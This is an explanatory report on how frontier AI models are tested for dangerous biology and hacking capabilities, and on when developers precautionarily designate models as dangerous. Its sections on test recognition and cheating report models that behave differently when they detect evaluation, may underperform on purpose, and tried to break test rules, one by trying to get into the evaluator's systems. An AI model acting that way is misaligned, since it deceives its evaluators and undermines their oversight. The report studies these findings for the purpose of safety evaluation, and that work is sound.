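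Such tools can spread quickly. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) describes OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents, and its offshoots as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Evaluators who tested a model before OpenClaw existed could not have tested the two together.

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch what users achieve with new tools and restrict access if necessary. Once people can download the model, the developer loses that option, and users can retrain the model for harmful purposes. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore recommends that developers do their elicitation testing before they release a downloadable model. Bengio and colleagues want the tests to include deliberately retraining the model for harm.

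### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly notice when they are in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that this rose from 1–2% of cases for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for experimental models. An OpenAI study from November 2026 compared six models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. Depending on the model, their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test and 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

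All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). How the models interpreted the test may explain the gap. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings. When they identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because they treated the warnings as a trick.

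The test cases were only roughly matched to real ones, and six models is a small sample. In the other direction, Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that misbehaviour can look more or less common than it is when a model recognises a test. OpenAI still finds the test useful for comparing models, because those that scored better also tended to do better in real use.

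Both findings show that a tester can't assume the direction of the error. But they are about how models choose to behave, so they don't show how much recognition distorts a test of ability. It is also hard to measure how often models recognize a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, so a tester who relied on disclosure would have missed most cases.

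Models may also underperform deliberately. OpenAI has evidence that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected, but most of it comes from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring.

### Leaked questions and forbidden shortcuts

A score can be too high because the model saw the questions during training. Suppose a biology test has 100 questions, 30 of which were in the training data, and the model remembers all 30 answers. If it can answer half of the other 70, it will score 65, though it would score only 50 on a test of 100 new questions. Test authors try to prevent this by putting distinctive strings of characters in their files, so that developers can find them and leave the files out of training.

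Models also look for answers during the test. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking tasks with clear rules and ran each model 475 times. All five tried to break the rules, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the computer that hosted the test. The share of runs with such an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these as minimum figures because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

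A success achieved by cheating would overstate how well the model does the intended task. According to National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”*, AISI says that, as far as it knows, no model cheated successfully in the results it reported. Testers with weaker monitoring may have published scores that include some cheating.

An attempt to cheat can also be evidence of a dangerous ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a model that was given a task made impossible by a set-up mistake. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. A tester who recorded only a failed task would have missed the most important result.

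### Test tasks and real work

Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can score, such as finding a hidden file. Real work often has vaguer goals and no immediate sign of success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that such scores had improved rapidly but that their real-world meaning remained unclear. They proposed measuring a model by how long people take to do the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate.

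A 50% success rate can lead to very different results in practice. Suppose a project has ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of completing each one. If a single failure ruins the project, the model will succeed about 0.1% of the time. If it can check its work and try each step up to five times, it will succeed about 73% of the time.

The same test score is more worrying for hacking than for laboratory work, because a hacker can often retry within minutes, although each failure may alert a defender. Someone growing a pathogen may lose weeks of work and scarce materials after a failure, and may not know which step went wrong.

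### Networks without defenders

Zero Energy also shows how a test can exaggerate what an attacker would achieve. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to the break-in. Its software lacked recent security updates, and AISI had turned off one Windows defence for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

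AISI plans to test both starting positions in future. An attacker would first have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace anyone watching it, AISI wrote in a passage quoted by Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical attempt lasted more than 15 hours, so a company with round-the-clock monitoring would have a good chance of noticing it.

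Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the test result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test probably overstates the danger to a bank with good security staff, but it may understate the danger to a small firm with old software and no security monitoring.

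### Written knowledge and practical skill

Biology tests often consist of written questions, because testers can ask those safely and cheaply. The British government said in a 2025 announcement that models were beating researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. But a person who has read the right instructions may still contaminate a sample or fail to notice the contamination. If practical skill is the main obstacle, a high written score overstates how much the model would help a novice.

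The obstacle may be smaller than it looks, since according to the same announcement, models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. Testers can find out only through trials with real novices, not by adjusting the written score.

### How testers set a margin

Developers can't remove all these errors, so some set an early-warning level, a score below the capability threshold at which they start a fuller assessment or strengthen the safeguards. In the earlier hacking example, where the danger level is 60 tasks out of 100, a developer could work out an early-warning level like this:

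| | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Level thought dangerous | 60 |
| Expected gain from attackers' better methods | −7 |
| Expected gain from new tools before the next test | −8 |
| Allowance for errors in those two estimates | −10 |
| **Early-warning level** | **35** |

The first two deductions are best estimates. If the developer stopped there, it would set its alarm at 45, and a model that scored just below that would have almost an even chance of becoming dangerous before the next test. The third deduction, of ten tasks, adds caution. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five tasks, it reduces that chance to about 2%, the threshold for acting in the earlier example.

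The developer can shrink the first deduction with stronger elicitation and the second with more frequent tests. If it tested twice as often and therefore expected new tools to add only four tasks between tests, it could raise the alarm threshold to 39 and have fewer false alarms. METR's example safety framework (2025) combines light tests at set points during development and release with fuller evaluations and safety margins.

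The right allowance for future progress is hard to estimate. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of some hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or rising about 70% in six months. It later predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every attempt that ran to the end.

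An early-warning level on that test would have given no warning, because the score went from zero to 100% in one generation. Developers need tests with steps of increasing difficulty, or credit for partial progress, so that the score starts to rise before the model can do the whole task. They can also assess the risks of future models. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 considered whether GPT-5 or near-future models could pose a catastrophic risk, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

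### The EU's safety margin

Companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

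The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is for the developers of the most advanced models, which its drafters expected to be only about 5 to 15 companies. It opens with recitals, statements of principle that guide how people should read the commitments. Two of them bear on caution:

- **Precaution.** Signatories recognise the important role of the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks where the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment. When they identify risks, they should therefore extrapolate from current rates of adoption and from the course of research and development.
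- **Proportionality.** Signatories recognise that the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks should be proportionate to those risks. So should the degree of scrutiny, in particular the level of detail in documents and reports.

The margin itself is in Measure 4.1. Signatories must define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They then decide whether the risks are acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of potential limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

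| Area | The code's examples |
|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | Capabilities improve after the assessment |
| Assessments of the risk | Testers fail to bring out the model's full abilities; similar assessments proved inaccurate in the past |
| Effectiveness of the safeguards | Someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them |

The code doesn't set a number for the margin or a method for calculating one. A developer must describe its margin in a report to the European AI Office, explain why the risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It has to publish a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risk, so the public may never see the margin.

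The Measure applies the margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The code has separate rules for making the earlier estimate more accurate. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they are worried about, and they should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The code also suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that follows these rules and then adds a large allowance for weak elicitation could count the same caution twice.

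Nearly all the examples in Measure 4.1 are reasons to think the danger is greater than it looks. Past inaccuracy could mean the danger is greater or smaller, but the Measure has no example of a test that overstates it. Elsewhere, the code includes a provision for testers to document how a test differs from the real world, which should reveal problems such as a test environment without defenders.

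Without a number, the margin depends on how much risk the developer will accept, and companies have said little about that. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers in 2025, and none reached 25% for defining its risk tolerance. If a company won't say what chance of disaster it would accept, outsiders can't tell whether its margin is large enough.

### Whether to raise every score

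A rule requiring developers to add a fixed amount to every score would be simple, easy for a regulator to check, and would make up for some of the ways tests understate what a model can do, but it could correct some scores too little and make inflated scores worse. Suppose the addition were 15 percentage points in two of the cases above. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Zero Energy with a five-hour limit would rise from zero to 15%, even though the model could succeed every time if it had longer. On the biology test with leaked questions, where the model's true score was 50%, its reported score would rise from 65% to 80%.

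A point on one test doesn't mean the same as a point on another. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. One more point might make no practical difference, or it might make an attack possible.

The correction should therefore depend on the test:

| Test | Likely error | What to do |
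|---|---|---|
| Hacking, with little time or few tools | Understates ability, perhaps greatly | Repeat it with more of both |
| Any task, with a version that refuses | Understates ability | Repeat it without refusals |
| Hacking, on a network nobody defends | Overstates success against well-guarded targets | Add defenders |
| Written biology questions | May overstate the help to a novice | Run trials with novices |
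| Behaviour, when the model recognises the test | Unclear | Compare with real use |

The errors in the table don't cancel out. Testers underestimate a model when they give it too little time, and they overestimate what an attacker could do with it when they leave out the defenders. A developer that assumed the two balance out could release a model far more capable than the developer thinks, on the assumption that every target has good security staff.

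Correcting a model's score upward is a reasonable default when the testers know that their set-up is weaker than an attacker's and have no time to repeat the test. Toxicologists make a similar correction when an important study is missing. The developer should state the reason for the correction and drop it once someone has run the better test. A hacking test with a short time limit may need such a large correction that the developer should treat the ability as unknown. Raising the score doesn't help with a written biology test that the model has already passed, because the developer still wouldn't know what a novice could do with the answers.

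## Acting because a capability cannot be ruled out

A developer makes a precautionary designation when tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold for a dangerous capability, and the developer treats the model as if it had. Anthropic and OpenAI announced four such designations between May 2025 and August 2026, two about biology and two about hacking. OpenAI later confirmed one of the hacking designations. A laboratory trial has cast doubt on the biology designations but has not settled whether they were correct.

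### Designations and findings

A developer that finds that a model has crossed a threshold makes a claim about the model, and outsiders can ask for proof. If the developer instead designates the model as a precaution, it commits only to the safeguards, and it can do so while believing that the model is probably harmless.

Developers end up acting on capabilities they cannot rule out because of how they test. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished tests that can rule a capability out from tests that can rule it in. The first kind sets a fairly low bar, so a model that falls short is probably below the threshold. The second kind sets a high bar and usually requires a trial in which people attempt a task with and without the model. Most of Anthropic's tests could only rule a capability out.

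A model that has cleared the low bar but hasn't been through the harder trial could be on either side of the threshold. A researcher who helped run such a trial wrote, in reflections published by METR, that developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks to run and much longer to prepare. Models are therefore likely to reach customers before anyone knows which side of the threshold they are on.

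### Four decisions

| Model and danger | Evidence at the time | Conclusion | Main safeguards | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4**, biological weapons, May 2025 | Clear gains over Anthropic's previous model, but weak in important areas | Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards | Filters against help with biological weapons; protection against theft | Unconfirmed; a trial that included the model found no significant help for novices |
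| **ChatGPT agent**, biology, July 2025 | A small gain over models already close to the High level | No "definitive evidence", but a "precautionary approach" | OpenAI's safeguards for High biological capability | Unconfirmed |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex**, hacking, February 2026 | Strong programming and reasoning, but no definitive evidence of High capability | OpenAI could not rule out High | Several layers of protection against misuse | Unconfirmed; OpenAI assessed a later model as High |
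| **GPT-6 Astra**, hacking, August 2026 | Large gains in internal tests, supported by expert assessments | OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Isolated testing, monitoring, a pause in some internal work | Confirmed on 1 September; released on 3 September |

Anthropic chose the safeguards for Opus 4 before it had finished testing the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to apply its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to need practice in running them.

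ASL-3 included a limit on how quickly data could leave the computers that held the model. Because a model is a very large file, the limit meant a thief would need a long time to copy it, giving Anthropic a better chance of noticing. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around its filters, and exempted some vetted customers from the filters.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed biology results for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. Outside testers gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts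 thought the agent could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set a less experienced person back by months.

OpenAI's main argument was that small improvements add up. Each recent model had been only slightly better than the one before, and the previous ones were already close to the High level. A developer that only asks whether each model is much more dangerous than its predecessor could cross the threshold without noticing. The argument shows that the developer must act at some point in the sequence, but not that ChatGPT agent was the right point.

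OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) uses almost the same wording about hacking. GPT‑5.3‑Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. By August 2026 OpenAI had assessed another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, so if GPT‑5.3‑Codex had not reached that level in February, the precaution was probably early by no more than six months.

OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra much faster. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of striking test results. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI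 stopped any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and monitored the model even during training.

### How close Opus 4 came to the alert line

Anthropic "could not rule out" the danger even though Opus 4 stayed below the alert line in the most direct test. In that test, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Experts from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

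| Group | Average score | Compared with the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, and every participant made errors that would have been critical. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the ratio was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger.

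With so few people, that was reasonable. Anthropic reported the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If those ranges are standard deviations among individual participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, so the true ratio could easily be above 2.8. On the same assumptions, Sonnet 4's interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, which is entirely below 2.8. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the extra safeguards.

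Anthropic also had evidence from Deloitte's experts, who questioned the model over three days and thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. However, outside testers found that the model still did poorly in other important parts.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, complained that outsiders could not tell where the 2.8 and the 5 came from. They also noticed that if the internet-only group scores 25%, a fivefold improvement means a score of 125%, which no model could have reached unless the grading scale went above 100%. They thought AI companies' tests gave only weak evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but they still considered Anthropic's precaution "largely justified" because the danger was plausible and the tests could not rule it out.

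### The laboratory trial

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. In the summer of 2025, a non-profit called Active Site tested novices in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups, who worked for eight weeks without a teacher on tasks that together represent making a virus. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

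The trial is direct evidence about Anthropic's alarm because the models included Claude Opus 4. It is less direct evidence about ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released three weeks after the trial began.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The risk ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, or 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

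The result rules out a very large effect under these conditions. If AI had given participants the 27% chance of success that the median forecaster predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the internet and AI groups, but their result doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate. They had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that nearly doubled the success rate.

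Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

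The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but that doesn't show the model was safe, because the two ratios measure different things. Anthropic's ratio compares average scores for written plans, while the trial's compares the numbers of people who completed practical work. Nobody has worked out what one implies for the other.

The trial's conditions also differed from an attacker's. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might learn to use the models better than the participants did. Two in five participants in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do.

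The trial tested novices rather than experts. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. If so, a trial with novices is the wrong place to look for an early warning. That is a reasonable criticism of how others have used the trial, but Anthropic's threshold was about people with basic technical training, and most participants were undergraduates.

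### What forecasters expected

While the trial was running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people who did not yet know the results. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median prediction of the share who would succeed | Internet only | With AI |
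|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

All these predictions were too high for the AI group, and the virologists' were the furthest off. Laboratory experience may make it harder to imagine how often beginners fail, but with only 17 virologists, the difference could be due to chance.

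A few months after Anthropic's decision, the median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. A developer that ignored this possibility in May 2025 would have been more confident than the experts were, and Anthropic did not have the trial's results until long afterwards.

The results changed opinions only a little. Parry and colleagues had also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, they gave a median of 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought much of the risk depended on things the trial did not measure.

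### Novices at a computer

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped novices. Novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems that could be solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three.

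The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so people who learn to use them well could get better results from them. The study was small. Ten people without a science background did most of the written work, and 47 others each typically did one programming task. Participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried.

Both studies used models from about the same period, and their results are compatible, since AI may greatly improve a novice's answers without helping much in the lab. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026), Active Site researcher Joe Torres complained that the models quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice (listed in Homeland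 Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, November 2026).

A better model might not have helped participants much if they had failed only because they lacked practical skill, but newer models could do more for them if they failed partly because of bad advice. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about those of late 2026. In September, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) called the evidence on laboratory work mixed and cited the same trial. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models.

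On this evidence, the alarm about Opus 4 was probably false for laboratory work by novices. The trial did not test whether the model would help someone obtain materials or use a weapon, so this part of Anthropic's threshold remains untested. There is less evidence about ChatGPT agent. The agent's particular strength was finding and combining information, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues measured than to laboratory work.

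### What confirmed the cyber alarm

OpenAI needed only 25 days to replace "cannot rule out" with a finding about Astra. The model had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known software flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered two further flaws and used them in an attack. Nobody had reported these flaws before, so Astra could not have remembered them from its training data.

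OpenAI's experts then tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control.

This was strong evidence of ability, but it came from the company that had raised the alarm, and the published examples covered only a few systems, while the definition of Critical refers to "many". AISI's Zero Energy results, published in December 2026, provided independent evidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed attempt, and it had to find its own way in because AISI had not planted one. AISI judged that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

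AISI did not show that Astra could defeat a well-guarded company, because nobody was defending the network. But OpenAI's threshold is about what the model can do to a well-protected target, and two organisations using different methods now agree that it can do a great deal. It is reasonable to count this as a true alarm.

The biology alarms took longer to check because the dangerous work happens outside a computer. AISI could run the whole attack on a simulated network in hours or days, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per attempt. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. It did not fully answer the main question.

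### GPT-2 as an early alarm

People who think AI companies exaggerate danger often mention GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model, which could write several paragraphs of fluent text, in February 2019, but withheld the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, other researchers had published their own copy.

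GPT-2 now looks harmless, and as far as anyone can tell, the full model did little damage after its release. By that standard, the alarm was false. When OpenAI withheld the model, it said it was unsure whether the decision was right and described it as an experiment in how to release such systems. The nine-month delay probably did little harm to OpenAI, which was not selling the model, or to researchers, who could use the smaller versions.

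The case is harder to judge than those of 2025 and 2026 because OpenAI had not set a threshold in advance, so nobody could say which test results would have shown the model to be dangerous or safe. OpenAI had to rely on whether misuse appeared, but a lack of reported misuse could also have meant that nobody had noticed it.

### Judging an alarm in hindsight

A developer can be right to raise an alarm that turns out to be false, because whether the decision was a mistake depends on what the developer knew at the time.

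In the earlier invented case, stronger safeguards cost $200 million and would prevent an expected $10.2 billion of harm if the model were dangerous. If the developer puts the chance of danger at 10%, the safeguards prevent an expected $1.02 billion of harm, so the developer should buy them. Nine times out of ten, later evidence will show that the model was harmless and that the developer spent the $200 million on a false alarm. Buying the safeguards would still have been a good decision given the 10% estimate. A developer that skipped them at the same estimate would be making a bad decision, even though the model would usually turn out to be harmless.

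To show that Anthropic made a mistake in May 2025, a critic would have to argue from the evidence then available that the danger was too unlikely to justify the cost. The Active Site result can't do this by itself, since Hong and colleagues published it nine months later. The trial on written plans, the outside experts' reports and the forecasters' expectations all suggest that the danger was a serious possibility.

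A critic could still argue that Anthropic should have released the model with its ordinary safeguards and tightened them if a trial found a problem. METR's researcher thinks such a delay might be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can change the safeguards later. But he points out that good filters take months to develop. A developer that started work only after a trial found a problem would have a dangerous model on sale in the meantime, with no tested protection. He thinks companies should build and try out safeguards early, partly because early use helps them refuse fewer harmless questions.

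That argument justifies preparing the safeguards before the danger is proven, and perhaps testing them on customers for a time. It gives less support to keeping them at full strength for years if the danger never appears.

The safeguards must also work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from the models despite their safeguards. Most of those models predated the ASL-3 filters, so the figure supports Anthropic's view that it needed better safeguards. It also shows that a company can announce safeguards that stop very few people.

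### Why four cases are too few

One of the four alarms has proved true so far. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of true alarms would be about 0.6% to 81%. That range is consistent with developers raising the alarm far too readily or waiting until they are nearly sure.

The decisions aren't a random sample either. Three came from one company, and the two biology alarms concerned models of the same generation, so if one was false, the other probably was too. The three unconfirmed cases may also never be confirmed, so any count depends on how one classifies them.

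More cases would help only if developers gave probabilities. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave one in its announcement, and "cannot rule out" could mean a 3% chance or a 60% chance. If a developer had put the chance of danger at 5% for each of 100 alarms, good calibration would mean that about five proved true, and 30 would show that it had underestimated the danger. Without that estimate, nobody could tell whether five true alarms were too few or too many.

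A policy can also look excellent because every alarm was correct, even though the developer missed several dangerous models that it never examined closely. Finding those misses would require testing models that raised no alarm as thoroughly as those that did, and developers have little reason to pay for that.

### A plausibility condition

Taken literally, the rule "treat a model as dangerous unless you can rule it out" would class every model as dangerous, including GPT-2. Like any rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer, it needs a standard that a harmless model can meet.

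In practice, both companies have applied a narrower rule. On the day Anthropic designated Opus 4, it ruled out the same danger for Sonnet 4 and the next level of danger for Opus 4. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology but not in cybersecurity, where the agent did about as well as earlier models. Each of the four designations followed a positive sign of danger, such as a clear improvement on a relevant test.

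Neither company stated in advance how strong that sign had to be. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8, and the company treated 2.53 as too close and 1.70 as far enough below. It is unclear how it would have treated 2.1. A developer that decides this after seeing the result could clear a model because it is commercially important.

A workable condition would require the developer to identify a realistic way the model could cause severe harm and show that the model can already do some of the difficult steps. The developer could then make a designation if the chance of danger, including the uncertainty in the tests, exceeded its threshold for acting. One way to express this is a confidence interval that includes the alert line, as with Opus 4. A developer that wanted fewer alarms would then have a reason to run larger trials, as happens with the benchmark dose in toxicology.

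### Alarms as publicity

A company that announces that its model may be too dangerous to release normally is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful, and the public may hear little else. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME exclusive on the launch of Opus 4, opened with Anthropic's chief scientist saying that the latest models might be able to help terrorists create biological weapons. Critics had accused OpenAI of using its warnings about GPT-2 as publicity.

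A developer's interest in publicity doesn't show whether the danger is real. OpenAI had as much to gain from publicity about Astra as from publicity about GPT-2, and the Astra alarm was true. Developers also have a motive to understate danger. Ho and Berg point out that a company can avoid delays and restrictions by testing too little or reporting less danger than it found.

The company's actions after the announcement are better evidence of its sincerity. OpenAI stopped some of its internal work on Astra and delayed the release, which cost it money. A company that wanted only attention could have published the warning and kept to its schedule. Outsiders can also check whether the developer followed a rule it wrote before knowing which model would trigger it, and whether it let independent testers examine the model.

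If the public repeatedly hears only that a model is "dangerous" and then sees nothing happen, people may pay less attention to the next warning, even if each alarm was reasonable. A developer that considers its model probably harmless could reduce this effect by saying so, though this would make the announcement less exciting.

### Whether the precautions end

Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it was still studying Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Neither company appears to have lifted any of the four designations since.

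Precautionary designations have passed from one model to the next. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in biology, as it had other recent models. OpenAI has strengthened its protections against hacking with each major launch since then. It has no reason to withdraw Astra's designation, because it later found that the model had the capability it had assumed.

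OpenAI resumed the training it had paused, and Anthropic narrowed the biology filters on Claude Fable 5. These changes reduced the burden on the developer or its users but left the models in the same category.

There may be good reasons to keep the designations. Later models such as Fable 5 are more capable, so a precaution that was premature for Opus 4 may have become necessary a year later. False alarms also do less harm now that filters are cheaper.

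But a developer would have little reason to lift a designation even if it were wrong. By the time a long trial is over, the company has usually replaced the model, and few companies will pay $1.9 million to clear a model that customers no longer want. Executives, like drug regulators, also risk more blame for removing a protection than for keeping one. The developer then applies the old model's safeguards to the new one, and may never revisit whether the old model had the capability.

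The European Commission addresses this problem by keeping precautionary measures under review while research continues. A developer could do the same by naming, on the day of the designation, the study that would settle the question, who will run it, when it is due and what result would end the precaution. Anthropic said that it was funding longer studies of laboratory skills, but it did not say what result would be good enough. When the Active Site trial reported an upper limit of 2.62, there was no published figure to compare it with.

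## How much caution uncertain estimates warrant

Two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about what a developer should do next. One would hold the model back until the developer has shown that it is safe, while the other would not restrict it until somebody has shown that it is dangerous. Others think both focus too narrowly on one model, because attackers may already have something equally capable, or a less careful company may release a similar model next month.

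Few people in this debate object to comparing expected losses. They disagree about what figures to use for the chance of danger, the size of the harm or the cost of safeguards, and about who should choose them.

### Showing safety first

After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators of offshore platforms to submit safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator must accept it before the platform can operate. *Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes similarly requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that they are keeping the risk below an acceptable level.

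The argument for conservative assumptions is that a severe enough harm can't be undone. Weak tests will often miss the danger, and the developer is best placed to run better ones.

Clymer and three co-authors described in *Safety Cases* (2024) what a developer could argue:

- **Inability.** The model is too weak to cause a disaster, even if it tried or someone asked it to.
- **Control.** The model might be able to cause one, but monitoring and other restrictions would stop it.
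- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause a disaster if it tried, but it would not try.
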